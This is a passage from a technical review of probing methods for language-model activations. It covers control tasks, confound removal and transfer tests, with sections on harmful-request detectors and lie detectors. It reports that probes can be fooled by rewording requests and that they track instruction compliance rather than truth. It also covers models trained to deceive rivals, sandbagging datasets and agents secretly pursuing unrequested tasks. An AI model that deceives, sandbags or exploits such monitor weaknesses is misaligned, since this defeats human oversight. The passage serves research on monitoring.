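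Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. The table gives accuracies in per cent and selectivity in percentage points.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
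| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The two probes' accuracies on the real task are almost identical, but the large network also scored 92.8 per cent on a meaningless task. Its 97.3 per cent on the real task is therefore weak evidence that the activations encode parts of speech in any accessible form. The linear probe memorised less, though its 71.2 per cent on the meaningless task is still high. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the large network did slightly better with the random rules than with the real ones, so its selectivity was −0.7.

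Control tasks also help researchers choose a probe. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units greatly reduced memorising and barely lowered accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also worked for parts of speech, because the real task takes fewer examples to learn than a list of arbitrary tags. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, did not reliably help.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies control tasks to current language models, assigning a random label to each distinct word form, and compares linear probes with small networks. Where the network is less selective, the paper attributes its extra capacity to "spurious correlations". That claim goes beyond what the test measures. A control task measures how easily a probe can learn arbitrary labels for words, so a drop in selectivity shows that the probe can memorise more of them.

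Selectivity cannot reveal a confound such as language in the example of Spanish code and English prose. If a linear probe classifies every held-out sample correctly and scores 60 per cent on a two-class control task, its selectivity is 40 points. That number is the same whether the probe relies on the kind of text or the language, because neither accuracy depends on which property it uses. Selectivity can even be high when the confound is prominent, because a simple, strongly penalised probe can detect the confound but has little capacity to memorise the control labels.

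### What control accuracy depends on

Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that only the probe can learn the control task, since no model could have learned the random tags beforehand. Li and colleagues tested this by running a control task on trained and untrained versions of GPT-2. Logistic regression learned 48.8 per cent of the random tags from the trained model's activations and 35.8 per cent from the untrained model's. A small neural network learned 69.6 and 45.7 per cent. Each comparison used the same probe, so control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can identify a word from its activations.

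They ran into this problem because two baselines had led to opposite conclusions about their method. The method learns a prefix of numbers that makes the model itself output the label, instead of fitting a classifier to the activations. On the untrained model it was 13.1 per cent accurate, barely better than always guessing the most common tag, so it seemed to learn almost nothing on its own. Yet on the trained model it learned 74.5 per cent of the random tags, more than either probe, and so had the lowest selectivity.

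Despite the objection, selectivity remains useful for comparing two classifiers that read the same activations, because both have the same information available. This reasoning does not apply to the learned prefix, which changes the activations as the model runs. Comparing layers is also less straightforward. Hewitt and Liang found that parts of speech were slightly easier to decode from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 versus 96.6 per cent accuracy), but selectivity was lower at the first (26.0 versus 31.4). They suggested that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which may explain both results.

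Description-length probing, which Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, measures how much the activations help a probe learn the labels, rather than comparing a real task with a random one. A hypothetical sender transmits the labels in blocks to a receiver who already has the activations. If there are two equally common labels, the first block takes one bit per label. Both sides then train the same probe on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next one, where a label that the probe gave probability q takes −log₂ q bits. They retrain the probe on all the labels sent so far before each new block. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

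Suppose there are 16 labels and one probe needs only the first four to learn the task, after which it gives every correct label a probability of 0.9. The first four labels take one bit each and the remaining 12 take 0.15 bits each, so the total is 4 + 1.8 = 5.8 bits. If another probe guesses for the first eight labels before reaching the same point, the total is 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the second has a longer description because it had to learn more from the labels. Arbitrary tags for thousands of words would have a very long description because they would take many examples to learn. Braun cites Voita and Titov for the underlying problem that a flexible enough probe can recover any property that could be computed from the input.

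Description length accounts for memorising without a separate control task, but like a control task, it doesn't detect confounds. If the examples in one class always end in a full stop, a probe needs few examples to learn that, so the description is short and may well be shorter than the one for the intended concept.

### Control labels that preserve a suspected confound

Control tasks can be more useful when they target something specific that the probe might exploit. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, did this for a probe on step-by-step reasoning. They had a model write out its reasoning on a question and recorded the activation at each token. They then copied each activation, one at a time, into a run in which the model had to answer without any reasoning. They labeled an activation positive if copying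 it made the model answer correctly.

Activations from early in the reasoning are more likely to have this effect than later ones. A probe could therefore score well by estimating a token's position in the reasoning and predicting the success rate there. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this.

One kind of control probe was trained with a random label for each position, so that all activations at the 30th token, for example, had the same label. This is Hewitt and Liang's method with positions in place of words. The other kind was trained with the real labels shuffled among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate and made everything else random. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks, compared with 0.615 for the control probes with random labels for positions and 0.552 for those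 with labels shuffled within positions. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B were similar, at 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532.

The 0.552 is roughly what a probe of this kind gains from position alone. The real probes did better than that on every task and in both models, so position does not explain most of their success. On one task, though, the real probe for Qwen had an AUROC of only 0.524, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

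Unlike ordinary shuffling, this control preserves the link between the labels and a confound, so it can measure how much that confound contributes to the probe's performance. It accounts only for the confound the researcher chose to preserve. For example, most activations from the model's reasoning about easy questions may be followed by a correct answer. A probe that recognised easy questions would outperform both controls, because shuffling labels among questions removes the link between a question's difficulty and its labels.

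### Classifiers that see only the text

To check whether the wording of the examples reveals their labels, a researcher can train a classifier on simple features of the text instead of the model's activations. These features might be word counts, short sequences of characters, or measures such as length and punctuation. The classifier should use the same training and test examples as the probe. If it does nearly as well, the probe's score is no evidence that the probe has found anything beyond the wording.

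Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, applied this test to probes that detect harmful requests. As is common, they took harmful requests from collections such as AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. Probes on the last token of a request were more than 98 per cent accurate on held-out examples. Even at the first layer, where a model has done little processing, accuracy was 94 to 98 per cent. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often words or short phrases occur in each class and treat each one in a new text as separate evidence. These classifiers were 84 to 100 per cent accurate, and most exceeded 95 per cent.

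A probe and a baseline with similar accuracy may rely on different cues, and when both are almost perfect there are hardly any disagreements to examine. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with something harmless but keep the sentence structure and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased them to remove the typical phrasing, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent as harmless. The probes also flagged as harmful 40 to 80 per cent of a set of innocent questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

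So phrasing and vocabulary had a large effect on the scores, but harmfulness may have affected them too. Suppose harmful requests score around 5, their harmless rewrites around 3 and ordinary requests around −4, with a threshold of 0. The probe would flag every rewrite, but it would also rank every harmful request above its harmless version. Reporting an AUROC for the harmful requests against their rewrites would have distinguished this case from one in which harmfulness has no effect on the scores.

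The same problem affects the study's most dramatic figures. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one pair of collections and tested them on others. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 30.5 per cent on harmful requests from HarmBench, and to between 0.4 and 43.4 per cent on those from AdvBench. Because the test sets contain only harmful requests and the threshold was fixed, we can't tell whether the probes became worse at ranking harmful requests above harmless ones or the threshold no longer fit.

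One of the probes for Gemma-3-27B shows how little we can learn about ranking from the accuracies. It flagged none of the HarmBench requests and 10.2 per cent of the harmless prompts from the Dolly collection. The flagged Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench request, so the AUROC for the two sets cannot exceed 0.898. The reported figures are compatible with an AUROC of 0.898, if every HarmBench request scored above the remaining Dolly prompts, and with an AUROC of 0, if every HarmBench request scored below them.

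*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, October 2026) reports AUROCs for similar detectors. David and Fomin used 13 collections of prompts, nine of which contained malicious ones, and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, a probe at a single token had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.98 when it ranked each collection's malicious prompts against a common pool of harmless ones. Its AUROC was 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.98 on AdvBench. For a Llama model of the same size, Wang and colleagues had reported accuracies of 7.5 to 29 per cent on HarmBench and 15.2 to 41.7 per cent on AdvBench.

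David and Fomin trained on many collections and Wang and colleagues on only two, and the more varied training data may well have produced a better direction. The comparison still shows that a probe's ranking can stay largely intact on prompts from a new source. The probes were still weak as monitors. With a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the Llama probe caught between 5 and 78 per cent of the malicious prompts, depending on the collection. Adding a short instruction to classify the request raised the average AUROC by almost 4 points. An instruction with the meaningless labels A and B improved the ranking about as much as one with the labels malicious and benign. David and Fomin explicitly do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

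A text-only baseline can mislead in both directions. Some concepts, such as requests about emergencies, depend partly on wording, so a text classifier's success on them does not count against the probe. If the text classifier does poorly, there may still be a confound that it is too crude to pick up. For instance, a classifier that uses only word counts cannot detect that a question is laid out like an exam if the words are the same. It helps to try several kinds of text features and to look at how the probe performs on the examples that the text classifier gets wrong.

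### Regressing out suspected confounds

Another way to deal with a suspected confound is to remove it from the activations before fitting the probe. The researcher records the confounds for each example in a list f, such as the text's length and source, and uses linear regression to predict each number in the activation h from that list. Subtracting the prediction leaves a residual:

r = h − (a + Bf)

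The term a is a list of constants, and B is the table of regression coefficients. The researcher then fits a new probe to the residuals. If this probe still predicts the labels on held-out data, the original result did not depend entirely on linear effects of the listed confounds. For length, the regression removes only a straight-line trend, so an effect that is strongest for medium-length texts would remain.

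When a confound has two values, the regression simply subtracts each group's average activation from the activations in that group. In the earlier example, the activations were (1, 3), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−1, −3), where the first coordinate represents the concept and the second the confound. The average is (0, 3) where the confound is high and (0, −3) where it is low. Subtracting these averages leaves the residuals (1, 0) and (−1, 0), which a probe for the concept separates perfectly.

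Sahoo and colleagues used this method in their study of reasoning. They took 250 problems from each of three datasets, treating LogiQA as deductive reasoning, ARC-Challenge as inductive and αNLI as abductive (finding the best explanation for some observations). At layer 32 of Qwen3-14B, a probe classified the kind of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy. After they regressed out the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the model's response, accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, close to the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing. They concluded that format explained the entire separation and that the activations held no geometry specific to reasoning.

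The fall to chance does not support that conclusion, because the dataset and the label were the same variable. All the LogiQA problems, and no others, were labelled deductive. Regressing out the dataset subtracts the average activation of each of the three datasets from the activations in that dataset, so the average residual is zero for each dataset and therefore for each kind of reasoning.

A linear probe can't separate the classes here because their averages no longer differ along any direction. Logistic regression with all its weights at zero gives every class the same probability. When the classes are equal in size, changing the weights can lower the loss only if the class averages differ along some direction. The loss has no other low points, so the best probe gives every example the same prediction. This follows from the algebra, so even a model with a perfect representation of the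 three kinds of reasoning would have given the same result, apart from small deviations caused by the regression penalty and the splitting of the data.

The same thing happens in the two-coordinate example if the data contains only (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The average where the confound is high is (1, 3), and subtracting it leaves (0, 0), which removes the concept along with the confound.

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that regressing out the dataset may have removed genuine signal, and they suggest regressing out only the number of options and the length. Their other checks are more informative, though not decisive. When they left out αNLI, whose problems have two options instead of four, the probe remained almost perfect, so the number of options was not the only cue. They report that a classifier using only that number was 33.3 per cent accurate. But a rule that answered "abductive" for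 two options and "deductive" for four would be right two-thirds of the time, so that check probably contains an error. The study establishes that the probe's 100 per cent accuracy is not evidence of distinct representations of reasoning, but it leaves open whether such representations exist.

### What a fair test would need

The suspected confound has to vary within each class. A study of reasoning would need either one dataset that contains several kinds of reasoning, all with the same layout and number of options, or several datasets for each kind. Sahoo and colleagues propose a benchmark with a uniform format and a study of the different problem types within LogiQA.

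Even then, a strong correlation between the concept and the confound can distort the regression. Suppose the first coordinate tracks the concept and the second tracks the confound. Of 100 positive examples, 90 are at (1, 3) and ten at (1, −3), while of 100 negative examples, 90 are at (−1, −3) and ten at (−1, 3). The examples with a high confound average (0.8, 3), because most of them are positive, and those with a low confound average (−0.8, −3). Subtracting each group's average moves the typical positive examples to (0.2, 0) and the typical negative ones to (−0.2, 0). They could still be separated without noise, but the gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 0.4 along the concept coordinate, so accuracy could drop sharply with realistic noise.

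Comparing examples within a class avoids this. The two kinds of positive example differ by (0, 6), and so do the two kinds of negative example. This difference contains only the confound, and removing its direction from every activation leaves the concept coordinate at 1 or −1. If the concept and the confound were perfectly correlated, each class would be missing one of the two kinds. The researcher could not compute the difference, and would know from this that the data cannot separate the concept from the confound.

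Klein tested such a method on short biographies of surgeons and nurses, with gender as the confound. In the training data, 90 per cent of the surgeons were men and 90 per cent of the nurses were women. Using only that data, Klein computed the difference between men and women separately for each occupation and removed those directions before fitting logistic regression. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new probe ranked the occupations as well as an ordinary one. Changing only the gender in a biography moved the ordinary probe's score by 22 per cent of the average distance between surgeons and nurses, and the new probe's by 7 per cent.

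Removing a confound can also remove some of the concept's signal if the model represents the two properties along similar directions. In restaurant reviews, Klein found that the direction for opinions about the service had a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83 with the directions for opinions about the food, where 1 would mean that they pointed the same way. At a cosine of 0.83, removing one direction leaves only 56 per cent of the other vector's length. A drop in accuracy after such a removal could therefore mean either that the probe relied on the confound or that the removal damaged the concept.

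A researcher can check for both problems. A new probe for the confound should do no better than chance on held-out residuals. The researcher can also run the procedure on another label that the model is known to represent and that correlates about as strongly with the confound. If accuracy on that label collapses too, the procedure removes too much. *LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, presents a more thorough method and proves that it hides a property from every linear classifier. But even such methods cannot separate a confound from a label that always coincides with it.

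Removing a confound may also fail to improve a probe on new data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, 11 of which contained only one class. A classifier identified a prompt's collection from its activations with 89 per cent accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, a malicious-prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on held-out prompts from the collections used in training, and 0.912 when each collection was scored by a probe trained on the others. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of different probes, which may not share a scale. Fomin projected out the directions that identify the collections, but this did not close the gap. Those directions partly overlapped with the ones that distinguish malicious prompts.

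### Measuring the excess over a nuisance baseline

One can also leave the activations unchanged and measure how much better the probe does than the best classifier built from the confounds alone. Braun developed a test of this kind for benchmark contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the questions later used to test it. The test involves training a probe to separate suspect questions from similar ones that the model cannot have seen. If the two sets differ only in whether the model has seen them, the probe's success would indicate contamination.

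Texts a model saw in training usually differ from unseen texts in other ways too. An earlier probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on texts from before and after a model's training cutoff, which also differ in topic and style. When the seen and unseen questions came from the same dataset, AUROC was 0.540 and 0.519 on two deliberately contaminated models. Braun's first requirement is therefore that someone who reads only the text should be unable to tell the two sets apart.

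No pair of sets meets this perfectly, so Braun also trains a nuisance baseline. Its inputs are average word embeddings, character sequences, measures such as length and punctuation, and how predictable the text is to another language model. One could then subtract the baseline's accuracy from the probe's and treat any excess as a sign of contamination. Braun tested this on simulated activations with no contamination, changing only the number of features in the baseline. The table gives percentages, and false alarms should not exceed 5 per cent.

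| Features in the baseline | 96 | 400 | 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the baseline | 65.2 | 60.9 | 57.0 |
| False alarms | 3.0 | 53.0 | 98.8 |

With the same number of examples, a baseline with more features than the probe fits more noise and predicts less well. Any text-only baseline can have this problem, because a table of character sequences can easily have far more columns than an activation has numbers. A probe that beats such a baseline appears to have found extra information, but it may only have had fewer features to fit.

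Braun's solution is to test how accuracy changes across layers. The test uses a weighted sum of the probe's excess accuracy over the baseline at each layer. The weights sum to zero, so the baseline's accuracy cancels out. For example, if the probe's accuracy is 60, 65 and 70 per cent at three layers and the weights are −1, 0 and 1, a baseline of 57 per cent gives excesses of 3, 8 and 13 points and a weighted sum of 10. A baseline of 65 per cent gives excesses of −5, 0 and 5 points and the same sum.

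But differences in wording can also become easier to decode at later layers. When Braun simulated this, false alarms rose to 72 per cent. A placebo comparison brought them back to 5 per cent. It involves splitting the unseen questions into two groups that differ in wording, training probes to separate the groups, and subtracting the resulting pattern across layers. Neither group was in the training data, so the pattern reflects wording alone. The placebo groups have to be as large as the sets under test. In one simulation, false alarms were 22 per cent when the placebo groups had half as many questions, and 7 per cent when the sizes were equal.

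The placebo was too noisy on real models. Braun applied the method to deliberately contaminated models and repeated the placebo with different random splits. The placebo results varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the shuffled-label scores used for comparison. One result had a p-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the placebo as exact. Including the placebo's uncertainty raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the test could not confirm the known contamination.

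## Testing on data where the candidate properties disagree

Text-only classifiers and other baselines measure how well a confound alone could predict the labels. To find out which property a fitted probe follows, a researcher can list the properties it might be tracking, work out how each would rank new examples, and test the probe, without retraining it, on examples where those rankings differ. The earlier probe was trained on Spanish code and English prose, so it would be tested on English code and Spanish prose.

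When two properties disagree on every test example, a probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1. If the probe ranks a pair of examples correctly for one property, it ranks that pair wrongly for the other, and ties count half for both. For example, if a probe is tested on English code and Spanish prose and its AUROC for code is 0.1, its AUROC for Spanish is 0.9.

A test on data where the two properties disagree shows which one affects the score more, but the other may affect it nearly as much. Suppose code adds 1 to a probe's score and Spanish adds 0.9. English code then scores 1 and Spanish prose scores 0.9, so the AUROC for code is 1.0. If Spanish added 1.1 instead, the AUROC would be 0, although the probe would hardly have changed. It is therefore best to test on all four combinations: English code, Spanish code, English prose and Spanish prose. Comparing samples that differ in only one property,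 such as a piece of code before and after its comments are translated, then shows how much that property affects the score.

### Truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) showed that the choice of training examples can make a truth probe score below chance on a deceptive model. A below-chance score is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the model has hidden or lost what it knows.

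The study uses a simple game. The system prompt states whether an access flag is 0 or 1, and a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for its value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and the code that links letters to values changes at random from trial to trial. If the flag is 1 and the code is K for 1 and L for 0, the candidate properties have these values:

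| Property | Ally asks | Rival asks |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 |
| Letter that encodes the prescribed answer | K | L |

The random code prevents a probe from succeeding just by predicting the next letter. But on ally trials the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same, so fitting a probe to either gives the same weights. On rival trials they are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two add up to 1.

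Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the last layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival trials, over three training runs. Its AUROC for the prescribed answer was therefore 0.994, because the prescribed answer on those trials is the opposite of the true value. The flag's true value was still linearly decodable, since a second probe, fitted to it on ally and rival trials together, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same rival activations in all three runs.

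The second probe must be using information in the activations beyond a weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role. The four combinations of answer and role are the corners of a square, and the two where the flag is 1 lie on a diagonal, so no straight line can separate them from the other two. The second probe is also not just the first with its sign reversed. If the ally-fitted probe ranked new ally trials correctly, reversing it would correct the ranking of rival trials but make the ranking of ally trials wrong.

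The second probe had about 700 training examples, including some rival trials with correct labels, while the first had about 350. Jayabahu did not compare the two kinds of training data with equal numbers of examples, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. A developer whose model has never been caught lying may have no labelled lies to add to the training data.

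The prompt states the flag's value, so the probe may be detecting a copy of the prompt's text. Jayabahu tested this with a version in which the model had to work out the flag by comparing two quantities. In a model instructed to deceive rivals, a probe fitted to both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated flag was already readable by layer 4. This late rise is evidence against simple copying. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably, so the test did not reproduce the main result.

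Fitting a probe on ally trials also does not guarantee that it will follow the prescribed answer. Two models learned to give rivals the same answer whatever the flag was, and the ally-fitted probes for these models had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth on rival trials. Even in the models where the last-layer probe ranked rival trials backwards, probes at some earlier layers ranked them perfectly. The training data fit both the truth and the prescribed answer, and which one the probe followed varied with the model and the layer. The main experiment did not test another candidate, the model's actual answer, because the trained model almost never departed from the prescribed one.

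### Refitting the probe for each condition

Researchers often compare how well probes perform across prompts or stages of training, and fit a new probe each time. A difference in the results may then come from the activations or from the probes.

Jayabahu measured how large this effect can be by giving Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts that told it in different ways to deceive rivals, without changing the model's weights. A probe fitted under one reference prompt and kept frozen for the other 14 had AUROCs on rival trials between 0.875 and 1.000. When Jayabahu instead fitted a new probe to the ally trials under each prompt, the AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own would suggest that some prompts reversed the model's representation of truth.

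Under one prompt, the refitted probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial under that prompt correctly, so ordinary validation gave no reason to prefer one over the other. This can happen because many directions separate the same examples. The rate at which the model deceived rivals does not explain the refitted probe's low score. That rate was 80.5 per cent under this prompt and 80.3 per cent under another, where the refitted probe's AUROC was 0.998.

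A frozen probe can also mislead. Jayabahu fitted probes to both roles in the game with a stated flag, then applied them to the version where the model had to infer the flag. AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in one model, but probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. Someone who looked only at the frozen probes might have concluded that the information was missing. A frozen probe shows whether an existing monitor still works under new conditions, while a refitted probe shows whether the label is still decodable. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

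### Transfer between deception datasets

Researchers can rarely switch real deception on or off directly, so they usually rely on shifted data instead. They train the probe on one kind of deception and test it on another, hoping that confounds in the training data won't recur in the test data.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to distinguish honest from deceptive instructions. They tested the probes on strategic deception, such as concealing insider trading and deliberately failing an evaluation. The results were encouraging, with AUROCs that Jayabahu gives as 0.96 to 0.999.

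A 2026 test on five smaller models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, gave very different results. It used three of Apollo's datasets, covering role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. Average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from a probe's own dataset, but 0.468 over the 30 tests on other datasets. Probes trained on role-play ranked the sandbagging examples largely backwards in all five models, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273. Reversing their scores would have given AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.84, but nobody could have known to reverse them without labelled sandbagging examples.

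These results do not contradict Apollo's, because the tests differ. The smaller models read text that the 70-billion-parameter model had written, and their probes were trained on complete role-play, insider-trading or sandbagging responses instead of short statements with opposite instructions. Format probably matters too, since the role-play responses are free dialogue and the sandbagging responses answer multiple-choice questions. Even the smallest model's probe separated held-out sandbagging examples almost perfectly, so it may have relied on a shortcut.

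A follow-up replaced each sandbagging response with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer. AUROC rose from 0.221 to 0.428 with a probe that averaged over the whole response, but fell from 0.577 to 0.385 with a separately fitted probe that averaged over the last four tokens. The transfer score therefore depends heavily on which tokens the probe averages over. The fixed sentence removed the original reasoning as well as the format, so the changes in score can't be attributed to format alone.

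Model size and the variety of the training data both seem to matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on 28 families of examples from their large collection of falsehoods. They built 76 per cent of the transcripts by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets. For example, an assistant might give a true or false answer and then be asked whether it answered accurately. "Yes" is honest if the first answer was true and a lie if it was false, so neither the first answer nor the word "yes" is enough on its own to determine the label.

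Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 at detecting when an AI agent was secretly working on a task the user had not requested. All their probes did much worse on the smallest model in each family. On most of the larger models, averaging linear probes from several layers gave an AUROC within 0.05 of the more complex designs, but on Kimi K3 it gave 0.89 compared with 0.98. Performance was still improving with the full training set of about 153,000 transcripts. These results make it less surprising that probes trained on small models and single datasets transferred poorly, but they do not show which property the failed probes were detecting.

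### Truth against likelihood, belief and compliance

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, investigated that question with tests in which truth conflicts with one suspected confound at a time. They had three models answer factual questions either as a normal assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most earlier probes ranked the assistant's true answers above the role's false ones. But each kind of answer came with its own system prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the role.

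To remove this cue, they placed both answers after the role's prompt. They then built three more datasets. In the first, examples of rewarded wrong answers made a false answer more likely than a true one. In the second, the prompt described a character who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13, but did not tell the model to express it. In the third, a correct answer broke a formatting rule and a wrong answer followed it. For instance, the model was asked to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

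The table gives AUROCs for truth on Llama-3.3-70B. All the probes are linear and differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same role prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
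| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus conflicting instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On the compliance test, all but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. The exception had an AUROC of 0.956, but it ranked the examples in the belief test completely backwards. The results suggest that many lie detectors give more weight to whether an answer follows instructions than to whether it is true. The probes may still use truth, since a slightly larger weight on compliance would be enough to reverse the ranking.

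The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes yes–no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, which makes true answers non-compliant and unlikely. As they acknowledge, its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 with role-play prompts is stronger evidence, because the training data contained no role-play of this kind. But true answers are also unlikely and non-compliant there, so the result doesn't rule out other confounds. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three conflict tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the role's prompt, so something other than the three candidate properties must have influenced it.

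Probes may also disagree partly because of how a lie is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a normal assistant, even when it agrees with the role. They chose this definition because the user receives the same false information whether or not the answer fits the role. Someone testing whether the model answers consistently with its current role would label the same answers differently, so a probe could pass one test and fail the other.

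### Truth directions that differ between tasks

Even without an obvious confound, a concept may not have one direction that works on all data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that the axis separating true from false statements was roughly perpendicular to the axis separating true from false among the negated versions of those statements. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) studied a related label, whether a model's own answer was correct, on seven datasets covering general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and mathematics.

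Probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of general-knowledge questions, but most other pairs showed large drops in AUROC. For most pairs, the cosine between the two probes' weight vectors was below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues also trained probes on six tasks and tested them on the seventh, where they performed much worse than a probe trained on that task. A more complex classifier that could switch between 16 small networks did no better. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports lower cosines, none above 0.31, between correctness directions for three tasks in five models.

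A low cosine between two probes' weights is weak evidence that the probes measure different things. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). The cosine is −0.8, but the probes' scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the second coordinate varies too little to affect either score much.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore used a measure that takes the variances into account:

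similarity = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in AUROC across pairs of datasets, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The close fit makes sense, because a probe that gives nearly the same scores as a good probe for the test data will rank that data well. But the measure needs a probe trained on the test task, so a developer cannot use it to predict how a probe will do on a task without labels. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) reports a weaker fit for difference-of-means probes, where the measure accounted for 79 per cent of the variation.

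Ying and colleagues' results also qualify the claim that truth has a separate direction for each task. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. They were close to chance on sycophantic lies, where the model changed its earlier answer to match the user's opinion. But a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them, so some direction works for them all, even though training on one dataset did not find it.

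Ying and colleagues removed several such general directions from the activations and could still find directions that worked for one kind of truth but were near chance for the others. They conclude that general and specific directions coexist, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of the two. This would explain why some researchers have found good transfer and others poor transfer using the same method.

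Ying and colleagues succeeded with joint training where Azizian and colleagues failed, but the results are compatible. Ying and colleagues trained their probe on examples of every kind of truth in the test, while Azizian and colleagues withheld the test task from training. When Azizian and colleagues included it, their joint probe did nearly as well as the specialised ones. The two studies also used different labels. A model can be sure of a wrong answer, so a probe trained to detect whether its answers are correct may partly measure confidence or the difficulty of the question instead, and the signs of difficulty may differ between arithmetic and biology.

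### What a failed transfer can mean

A probe that does badly on a new dataset may only have the wrong threshold. In Fomin's tests of malicious-prompt detectors, the best threshold ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Latent Undertow* (2026) describes a comparison that keeps the threshold at 0.5 on each new dataset, because adjusting it would test the adjustment as well as the probe. That is a fair test of a finished monitor, but it cannot show why a monitor fails. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) separates changes in ranking from changes in detection at a chosen threshold.

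Changing a probe's threshold cannot fix a poor ranking of answers. When Azizian and colleagues tested probes on a task left out of training, the probes accepted 34 per cent of wrong answers on average at the default threshold. Setting the threshold more cautiously reduced this to 9 per cent, but it also reduced the share of correct answers accepted from 52 per cent to 24 per cent.

If AUROC falls too, the next step is to fit a new probe to labelled examples from the new dataset. If the new probe also fails, the information may be missing, or it may be in other layers or tokens. If it succeeds, the label is decodable at that layer and those tokens, but the old probe's direction doesn't suit the new data. Either a confound or a set of related concepts can cause this mismatch. Training and testing a probe on both datasets shows whether they share a direction, as it did for sycophantic lies.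 Conflict tests like the one with square brackets can then show whether the original probe was following a particular confound.

An AUROC far below 0.5 is more informative than one near 0.5 because it shows that the probe's ranking is consistently reversed relative to the new labels, as with truth and the prescribed answer on rival trials. A small drop, by contrast, is common even under mild shifts. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), moving from textbook language to three other styles of medical question lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.095 on average.

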